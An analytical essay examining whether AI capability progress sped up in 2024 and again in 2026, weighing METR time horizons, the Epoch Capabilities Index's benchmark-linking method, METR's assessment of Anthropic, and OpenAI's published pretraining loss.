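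The method still doesn't guarantee that result. Release dates play no part in estimating a model's time horizon, so if the models' scores had levelled off, the line would have levelled off too. It is also an empirical fact that tasks which are harder for AI tend to take people many times longer. In its first report, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

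Over a shorter period, curves of other shapes can also fit the same data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, fits four plausible models to the results from the enlarged suite. The models match past results about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that its steepest point had already passed. They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a reliable forecast of their own, but their fit implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. A symmetric S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so if that point had already passed when Opus 4.5 led with a time horizon of 293 minutes, the ceiling must be lower than 586 minutes,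 or just under ten hours.

Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the same month. Its confidence interval includes values below ten hours, so this result alone doesn't rule out the ceiling. But Mythos then reached the limit of what METR's suite could measure, and there is still no sign of the predicted slowdown. A new S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the data, as METR's own discussion implies. When only the lower half of an S-curve is visible, tiny changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

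### Is a model with twice the time horizon twice as capable?

Lewis accepts that time horizons have real units but denies that they are units of capability. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426 more. If capability rose in proportion to hours, that one update to a commercial model would be a greater advance than all earlier progress, including the invention of computers and language models. The confidence intervals are wide, and on the 80 per cent horizon the step is only about 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. But the same oddity arises with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

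People's working times suggest a way to solve this problem. When a task gets harder in equal steps, the time a person needs tends to grow by a constant factor with each step. A child who hasn't learned the times tables needs much longer than an adult to multiply seven by eight, and an adult without a mathematics degree might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour. Few people would say that the student is hundreds of times as good at mathematics. If ability grows with the logarithm of working time, exponential growth in the time horizon means steady growth in ability.

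Lewis doesn't claim to have proved that the logarithm is right. Hours might be the better unit for someone who pays for work by the hour, while the logarithm is closer to how people usually talk about skill. Nguyen and Fithian's results favour the logarithm for one purpose, predicting the odds that a model will succeed on a METR task. There is much less evidence about abilities outside that suite. In a study of video understanding, METR found only a low correlation between the time a task takes people and AI success, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs. Where the time a task takes people doesn't predict whether AI will succeed at it, a time horizon isn't a meaningful measure of ability.

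METR's tasks also have clear answers that a program can check, and such tasks are the easiest to train models on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on 20 November, concluded that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

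METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. These ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank models without measuring how far apart they are, so they can't show whether the improvement is getting faster.

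## Did AI speed up in 2024, or did the tests change?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both rise faster from 2024 onwards. Their agreement looks like good evidence of a speed-up, because one is based on how long tasks take people and the other on benchmark scores. But new tests may explain part of the faster rise. Researchers released many in 2024, mostly of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which AI developers were then working hardest to improve.

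### How the index joins benchmarks

Most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks in use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, collected results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, and they had 1,324. To put all the models on one scale, they assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

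C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic curve used earlier for benchmark scores, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates discrimination with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 on the index):

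| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose that model X scores 27 per cent on an old test, model Y scores 73 per cent on the old test and 27 per cent on a new one, and model Z scores 73 per cent on the new one. If α is 1 for both tests, a score of 73 per cent puts a model one unit above the test's difficulty, and 27 per cent puts it one unit below. Y is then two units above X, and Z is two units above Y, so Z is four units above X even though they have no test in common.

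If the new test has an α of 2, the same scores put Z only one unit above Y, and so three units above X. The estimated distance between old and new models therefore depends on the discrimination of the tests that link them, which has to be estimated from the same data. If several models have taken both tests, and the log-odds of their scores vary twice as much on the new test as on the old one, the new test has twice the discrimination.

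Ho and colleagues used a computer program to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination (α) at 1, then adjusted them to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. It used no information about release dates, so the method doesn't force capability to rise over time. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which uses the same formula but gives a range of plausible values for each estimate.

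Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 because the data can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Epoch's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. It also says a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress.

### Can the method detect a speed-up?

Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. In one example, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Capability rose steadily until a set date and then faster, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose at a constant rate. They then fitted two joined lines to the frontier and counted a speed-up as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by a set ratio.

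With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models had sped up. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

The method's false alarms are more worrying, because it falsely detected a speed-up 38 per cent of the time on average when capability rose steadily. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 per cent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible speed-ups that need further investigation.

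The simulation also leaves out the most important problem here. Researchers write new tests with the latest models in mind, and those models may be better at what the new tests measure than at other things. The simulation can't show this effect because each simulated model has a single capability and takes a random set of tests.

The choice of benchmarks seems to have little effect on the average rate of progress. Ho and colleagues removed a random share of the benchmarks, re-estimated the yearly gain, and repeated this 100 times. The median gain was 0.54 in the paper's original units (before Epoch rescaled them), against 0.55 with every benchmark included, and 95 per cent of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. But this check covers only the average slope over the whole period, and any acceleration within that period could still depend on which benchmarks are included. Random removal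 also takes out old and new tests alike, so it mostly preserves any shift from older kinds of test to newer ones.

Another check looked only at benchmarks from 2024 or later, comparing those whose results AI companies had reported with those the companies hadn't reported. Models scored about two or three months' worth of progress higher on the reported ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This is some evidence against simple gaming of benchmarks, but because the check left out older tests, it can't show whether the newer ones favour reasoning.

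### The break in April 2024

On the real data, the paper's method identified a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just under the ratio of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

A later analysis by Epoch AI added models from before 2023 and covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them had set a new record, and Epoch fitted the trend to those:

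| | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per year before the break | 8.3 points | 6 to 11 |
| Gain per year after the break | 15.5 points | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured the bent line over a straight one, by factors of about 14 and 6. These factors are somewhat too high, because the criteria count the date of the break as one ordinary parameter, whereas Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the best. METR's time horizons had a smaller break in October 2024, when their growth sped up by 40 per cent.

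Epoch's scores also show how much the bend owes to one quiet year:

| | March 2022 | March 2023 | February 2024 | February 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model so far | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | o1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Index | 118.6 | 125.8 | 126.6 | 142.3 | 154.0 |
| Gain since the previous date | – | 7.2 | 0.8 | 15.7 | 11.7 |

The best score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with an interval from 115 to 133, so the lull may be partly due to measurement error. If GPT-4's true score were 122, the gains just before and after it would be 3.4 and 4.6 points. Either way, the gains after February 2024 are much larger than those before, so the lull affects when the break appears to happen more than whether there is one.

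Epoch links the break to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the confidence interval for the break had ended. Part of the mismatch may come from the fitting method, which required the two lines to meet. A sudden jump in September would therefore show up as a rise that began earlier.

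### Four measures and eight curves

The analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one, so it couldn't rule out a smooth curve. In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study that used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from models' answers to individual questions in several benchmarks
- an index built in the same way from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks

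Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t the time in years:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise | One line, or two joined lines if the data justify them |
| Straight line with a logarithmic bend | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
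| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch prepared the data in four ways to check that the results didn't depend on which models it plotted. The first version included only models that had set a record, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth also used daily values, but followed a sloping line from each record to the next, so that a company couldn't appear to speed up just by releasing models more often.

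A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more observation and repeated. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. Epoch then reran the comparison with some observations removed, and also counted a curve among the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5 per cent of the reruns.

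Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and across them a separate line for reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is much better evidence for an acceleration than for its exact shape. Epoch also chose the eight curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well, and nobody in early 2024 could have proposed a separate line for them.

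The three measures are also less independent than they look, because the main benchmarks in the mathematics index also count towards the ECI.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies haven't focused on in training. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

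Epoch warns that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields. A computer can check the answers in each, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Epoch AI later updated the split with models released up to mid-2026, and found gains of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning ones. But the figure of 6 averages two very different years: the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. So the index starts rising faster in 2024 even without reasoning models. Epoch acknowledges the split isn't clean, because companies were also using more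 reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about that time.

### How two joined tests can bend a straight line

A change in the tests could produce the same bend. Suppose that the best model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year. An old test has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, and a new test has a difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 2. An analyst who assumes that both have a discrimination of 1 would get these results:

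| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Score on the old test | 27% | 50% | 73% | – | – |
| Score on the new test | – | – | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Estimated ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Estimated gain | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The analyst uses the year-3 model, which took both tests, to link them. It scored 12 per cent on the new test. On a test with a discrimination of 1, that score would put the model two units below the test's difficulty, so the analyst sets the new test's difficulty at 5 instead of 4. In year 4 the best model scores 50 per cent and seems to have reached 5, a gain of two units in a year. The trend steepens at the point where the analyst switches from the old test to the new one to measure the best models, and the apparent speed-up equals the ratio of the two tests' discriminations.

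Lewis proposes a version of this explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have, on average, about 1.5 times the estimated discrimination of older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that pulls the estimates towards zero. If Epoch had ignored discrimination, a steady 8.3 points a year would have looked like 12.5 with a ratio of 1.5, or 16.7 with a ratio of 2. The observed figure is 15.5, so the effect could be large enough to matter.

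Epoch's other measures fit this account loosely. WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, shows no bend. In the mathematics index, the only older benchmark that Lewis lists has 30 to 40 per cent less discrimination than the newer ones, and the bend seems smaller than in the ECI. Lewis admits that the pattern there may be wishful thinking, since it would suit the argument.

METR's suite also combines different kinds of task. About a quarter are single software actions that take people only seconds, and most of the others are longer projects from a separate collection, HCAST. Lewis finds that models' total scores start to climb faster at about 25 per cent, roughly the score for completing all the short actions. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because many steps in a row have to go right, so a small improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of success,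 as it did for the ten-digit answer.

Both measures move from low- to high-discrimination tests at about the time reasoning models arrive. That shift could bend both trends, so on this view the two measures don't confirm each other.

The argument is weaker for METR than for Epoch. METR gives its whole suite to old and new models alike, so a change in the tests over time can't explain the bend, though a difference between its short and long tasks could. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon would have been about 9 hours instead of 12 if it had succeeded at the short tasks it failed, an oddity Lewis attributes to the join between the short and long tasks. The best time horizon in October 2024 was about 30 minutes. Growing from there to 12 hours takes 4.6 doublings, and growing to 9 hours takes 4.2, so the correction would make growth since then only about a tenth slower. This rough estimate covers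 one model and one symptom of the join, but the effect is much smaller than a 40 per cent speed-up.

### Why the estimated discrimination doesn't settle it

Unlike the analyst in the example, Epoch estimates each benchmark's discrimination. These estimates would correct the bend if the tests differed only in discrimination and enough models had scores on both the old and new tests. They might not if the new tests also measure a different mix of skills.

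Suppose that AI models have two skills, knowledge and reasoning. Old tests depend equally on both, while new tests depend on reasoning alone:

| | Yearly gain in knowledge | Yearly gain in reasoning | Gain on old tests | Gain on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2024 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If all the later models were run on both kinds of test, their scores would rise 1.5 times as fast on the new tests as on the old ones. In the fit, higher discrimination in the new tests would account for most of this difference, and capability would appear to rise steadily. If the later models were run only on the new tests, and a few models from before 2024 provided the link, the fit would show equal discrimination, and progress would appear to have sped up by half. The two cases differ only in which models were run on which tests.

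Epoch's data fall somewhere in between, because the best models score near the top of the old tests and weak models score near the bottom of the new ones. A higher estimated discrimination for the new tests could therefore reflect a real speed-up, an apparent one or a mixture of the two.

Ho and colleagues found signs that a single number doesn't capture some differences in skill between models. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, their formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

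The correction also relies on the earlier assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve. Ho and colleagues tried a different shape, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the scores equally well. The two shapes lead to broadly similar rankings, but the size of each step on the index depends on which one is used, and we evidently can't tell from the data which is right.

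Lewis calls the evidence for the rival explanation far from conclusive. The new tests may be more discriminating, and the index may correctly account for that. The difference in estimated discrimination could also arise because most results are for recent models. These models score near the top of easy tests and near the bottom of very hard ones, so their scores on those tests hardly vary and the tests get low discrimination estimates.

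### What counts in favour of a real speed-up

Companies did change how they trained models in 2024, and the effect is visible when models are compared at a single point in time. In late February 2025, the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, scored 137.6, while o1 scored 142.7. The five-point gap equals about ten months of progress at the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year. A change in the tests from one year to the next can't explain this gap, though it could still be larger on reasoning-heavy tests than on others.

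The timing is weaker evidence because reasoning models and reasoning tests arrived together, which fits both explanations, and because the index had started to climb before either o1 model came out.

The shift towards reasoning may also be legitimate. A children's mathematics exam tests recall of times tables, while a university exam tests whether students can construct a proof. The university exam's emphasis on reasoning is fair because harder mathematics requires more of it. If difficult work in general depends more on reasoning than easy work does, an index is right to give reasoning more weight at higher levels. In the two-skill example, whether progress sped up in 2024 depends entirely on how much each skill should count, which no statistical method can determine.

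WeirdML is the best evidence against a general speed-up. Low discrimination makes a benchmark's scores rise more slowly, but it does so both before and after a break, so if the relevant ability had started improving twice as fast, the slope should still have doubled. The result isn't strong, because there is only a year of data from before the break. It fits both a speed-up limited to the skills that companies trained and Lewis's explanation.

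Progress in mathematics and programming probably did speed up in 2024. The break in METR's trend is hard to attribute to new tests, and reasoning models were clearly ahead of others released at the same time. The estimate that progress sped up by a factor of nearly two is much less certain, since it comes from the measure most likely to be affected by the change in tests.

### Which re-analysis would decide it?

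Researchers could check this in two ways without new test results. First, they could repeat the simulation by Ho and colleagues with steady progress, but use the real record of which models were tested on which benchmarks and make the tests from 2024 onwards favour reasoning. If breaks as large as 1.85 appeared often, the index would be poor evidence of a speed-up. Second, they could estimate separate discriminations for the short actions and the longer tasks in METR's data, and see whether the break in October 2024 remains.

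A more decisive test would give every model the same questions. Lewis considered re-estimating the index from only the older or only the newer benchmarks, but didn't because so few scores would remain that noise could hide a real bend. Running more models on the same tests would solve this. Researchers could give models from 2022 to 2026 a fixed set of questions written before 2024, with a wide range of difficulty and separate results for knowledge and reasoning. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, could supply some of the harder ones. The main obstacle is access to old commercial models, although many weaker models from 2023 are free to download.

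If both sets of results began rising faster in 2024, the speed-up would be real and fairly broad. If only the reasoning results did, it would be real but narrower than the index suggests. If neither did, the index's apparent speed-up would have come from the tests.

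## Did progress speed up again in 2026?

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. OpenAI then published data in which its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Together, the two figures are weaker evidence of a second speed-up than they may seem, because they come from different companies, use different kinds of measurement, and put the change at different dates.

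### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

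METR measured the pace with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The data included publicly available Claude models and several unreleased ones, which METR identifies only by number. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate of the speed-up, which also draws on other evidence, is "around twice", but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

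The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's capability update two weeks later showed that models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide some of the recent gains.

Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AECI ratio is the part of the case that readers can debate, but METR's conclusion rests largely on other evidence.

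METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned hiring as a leading factor, and another favoured a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

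### Two companies, one doubling each

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, objects that the speed-up METR found may be the 2024 speed-up reaching Anthropic late. In this account, the 2024 break in the Epoch index came from OpenAI's models, which began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the rest and became the frontier. Anthropic's models show no break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled, a change visible in the ordinary Epoch index. Because they had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either break, they then caught up and took the lead.

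An invented example shows what this does to the frontier. Company A gains 6 points in the first year and 12 a year after that. Company B gains 8 points a year for three years and then 16:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 106 | 118 | 130 | 142 | 154 | 166 |
| Company B | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 140 | 156 | 172 |
| Best score | 100 | 108 | 118 | 130 | 142 | 156 | 172 |
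| Gain in best score | – | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Growth in the best score seems to speed up twice, from 8 points a year to 12 and then to 16, although each company sped up only once. Someone who heard about both doublings might conclude that progress was four times as fast as at the start, when it was only twice as fast.

METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account. In the example, Company B's pace doubles in year 4, but the best score's yearly gain rises from 12 points to 16, a ratio of 1.33. METR offers two other possible explanations for the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

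Nostalgebraist suspects the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI adopted first. Nobody credited the 2024 break to AI agents helping with research, because agents were too weak then. A similar break a year later at another company doesn't obviously need a new explanation.

The two explanations imply different trends. If Anthropic adopted a better training method, its scores should settle into a new straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If better models are speeding up the research that produces the next ones, the line should keep bending upwards. It is hard to tell a straight line from a slight bend with only a year of noisy scores. METR's view that other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025 is also consistent with both explanations.

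Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* why it matters which cause is right. If AI doubled the pace of progress while computing power grew no faster than before, a shortage of computing power for experiments isn't yet a tight limit on research. Davidson considers this evidence against economists who expect such shortages to cancel most of the benefit of automated research, but thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. If AI did not cause the doubling, research must have become more productive for some other reason, such as reinforcement learning. Davidson sees only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating once AI had taken over the research.

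### Redrawing METR's chart

The slope also depends on which Claude models are on the chart. Opus was Anthropic's largest family of models until the company introduced Mythos, and Sonnet is smaller than both. A new, larger size can raise the best score in one jump without any change in the pace of progress. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year and a larger model adds 8 points halfway through the year. The gain for that year is 23 points, so a straight line from the first model to the last is about 1.5 times as steep as before. Checking whether the pace has changed requires scores from models released after the jump.

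In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Including the newest ones raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, which are the strongest evidence against a one-off jump.

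In November, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different models and trend lines. Dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, which gives the ratio in the last row:

| Models and trend line | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
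| METR, all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, without Sonnet, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the faster pace starting ten weeks after the first Mythos | 1.69 times |
| dprkay, without Mythos and nearly all Sonnet models (34.8 points a year) | About 2.3 times |

Surprisingly, the last row shows faster progress when the most capable family, Mythos, is left out. The line then runs mainly through Opus models, which started lower and have been catching up. Dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have trained them on Mythos's output. The Opus models can't keep gaining 34.8 points a year while Mythos gains 27 to 29, because they would soon overtake it.

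Dprkay thinks progress is now about twice as fast, but that the ratio was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. The error bars are large enough that the bend could be noise that happens to match what people expected. Still, every ratio in the table is well above 1, and the lowest that METR found in its alternative analyses was 1.1. Anthropic's models probably started improving faster on these benchmarks, but the evidence that the pace doubled is much weaker.

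### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's evidence avoids the choice of benchmarks altogether. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Only afterwards does the developer use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it solve problems and follow instructions. To measure a base model's loss, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record how much probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next:

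L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token. A model's loss is 0.69 if it gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it gives each a probability of one quarter. Perplexity is e^L, which is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so loss is log-perplexity.

On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an article for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and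 about 17 per cent a year after it.

This record avoids several of the problems with benchmark indices. Every model was tested on the same text, so nobody had to link old tests to new ones. Loss also reflects small improvements, because it uses the exact probability of each token instead of marking an answer right or wrong. It has no pass mark or human level, and no score of 100 per cent at which a model stops improving, although it can only fall so far because some text is impossible to predict.

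Because the code is private, models are also unlikely to have memorised it from the Internet. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase the company's best held-out test. It also mentions a staff joke that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on that codebase. OpenAI therefore seems to have favoured this kind of test before the 2026 results came in, which makes it less likely that the company chose the test to suit them. But it decided to publish the record after seeing the results.

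### How firm is the break in February 2026?

The fit covers one company, one kind of text and few models, and the analysts chose the date of the break to suit the data, which makes it easier to find a break by chance. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes an update in which METR gives a range of four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend.

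The ratio varies so much partly because the earlier rate is close to zero. If the later rate stays at 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of about ten. A small error in the earlier rate therefore changes the ratio a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier.

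One possible error comes from the way models split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If a model's total loss on a passage is 100, its loss per token is 1.00 when the passage is split into 100 tokens and 1.11 when it is split into 90 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the later fall look more sudden. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again.

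Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He adds that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. If the sample includes code that OpenAI's recent models wrote, newer models might predict it more easily because it resembles their own output. Results on older code or ordinary prose would show whether this is a problem.

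The choice of models also affects this chart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. On a chart of only record-setting models, loss would fall sharply in early 2025, stay level for about a year and then fall again, so the earlier period would look less like slow progress. METR left OpenAI's newest internal model out of its fit, but this didn't create the break, since that model has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2.

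### Two years of research arriving at once

A sudden fall in loss can have causes other than AI speeding up research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the data mostly fit what was already public. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. The company could also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2, enough time for another large training run, which usually takes three or four months.

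The size of the fall fits this account surprisingly well. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to February 2026, loss fell by about 0.086 at METR's earlier rate. In the nine months to November, it fell by about 0.117 at the later rate. That is 0.203 in total over roughly 4.7 years, or 0.044 a year. If research had moved at that steady pace, the 0.086 recorded by February 2026 would represent just under two years of progress, although almost four years had passed. The difference is also just under two years, about as long as the delay that Brockman's remark suggests.

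The calculation can't prove that the delay caused the break, because any curve that bends this way implies some delay. But it shows that the delay could explain the numbers without any rise in the underlying pace of research. Gw considers this the leading explanation, without claiming that it's certain, and faults METR for leaving it out.

Later models should help show whether the speedup is temporary. If it came from a backlog of research and spare computing power, loss should fall more slowly again once these run out, at about 0.044 a year. If AI has permanently sped up research, loss should keep falling by about 0.156 a year or more. Even holding that rate would be unusual, because equal reductions in loss normally require larger and larger increases in training compute.

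Anthropic's record gives some support to the delay. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors.

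Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect this difference if much of the change at OpenAI came from its earlier standstill. However, the two companies used different text, so their slopes can't be compared directly, and since Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster, a shared cause may have affected both.

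### Why do the benchmark indices not bend?

If OpenAI's base models suddenly improved, its benchmark scores should arguably have started rising faster too. In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich report that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index (MCI) has a break at that time. Kinniment and colleagues described the MCI's method in METR's November capability update.

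The note's proposed explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens while working on a problem, and it does better if it has learned to use them well. Loss doesn't measure this ability, because the base model only predicts existing text. Both benchmark indices reward it, because they let models write varying amounts before answering.

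In an invented example, an index rises at the same pace while its sources change:

| Yearly gain from | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better base models | 2 points | 10 points |
| Better use of output | 13 points | 5 points |
| Total | 15 points | 15 points |

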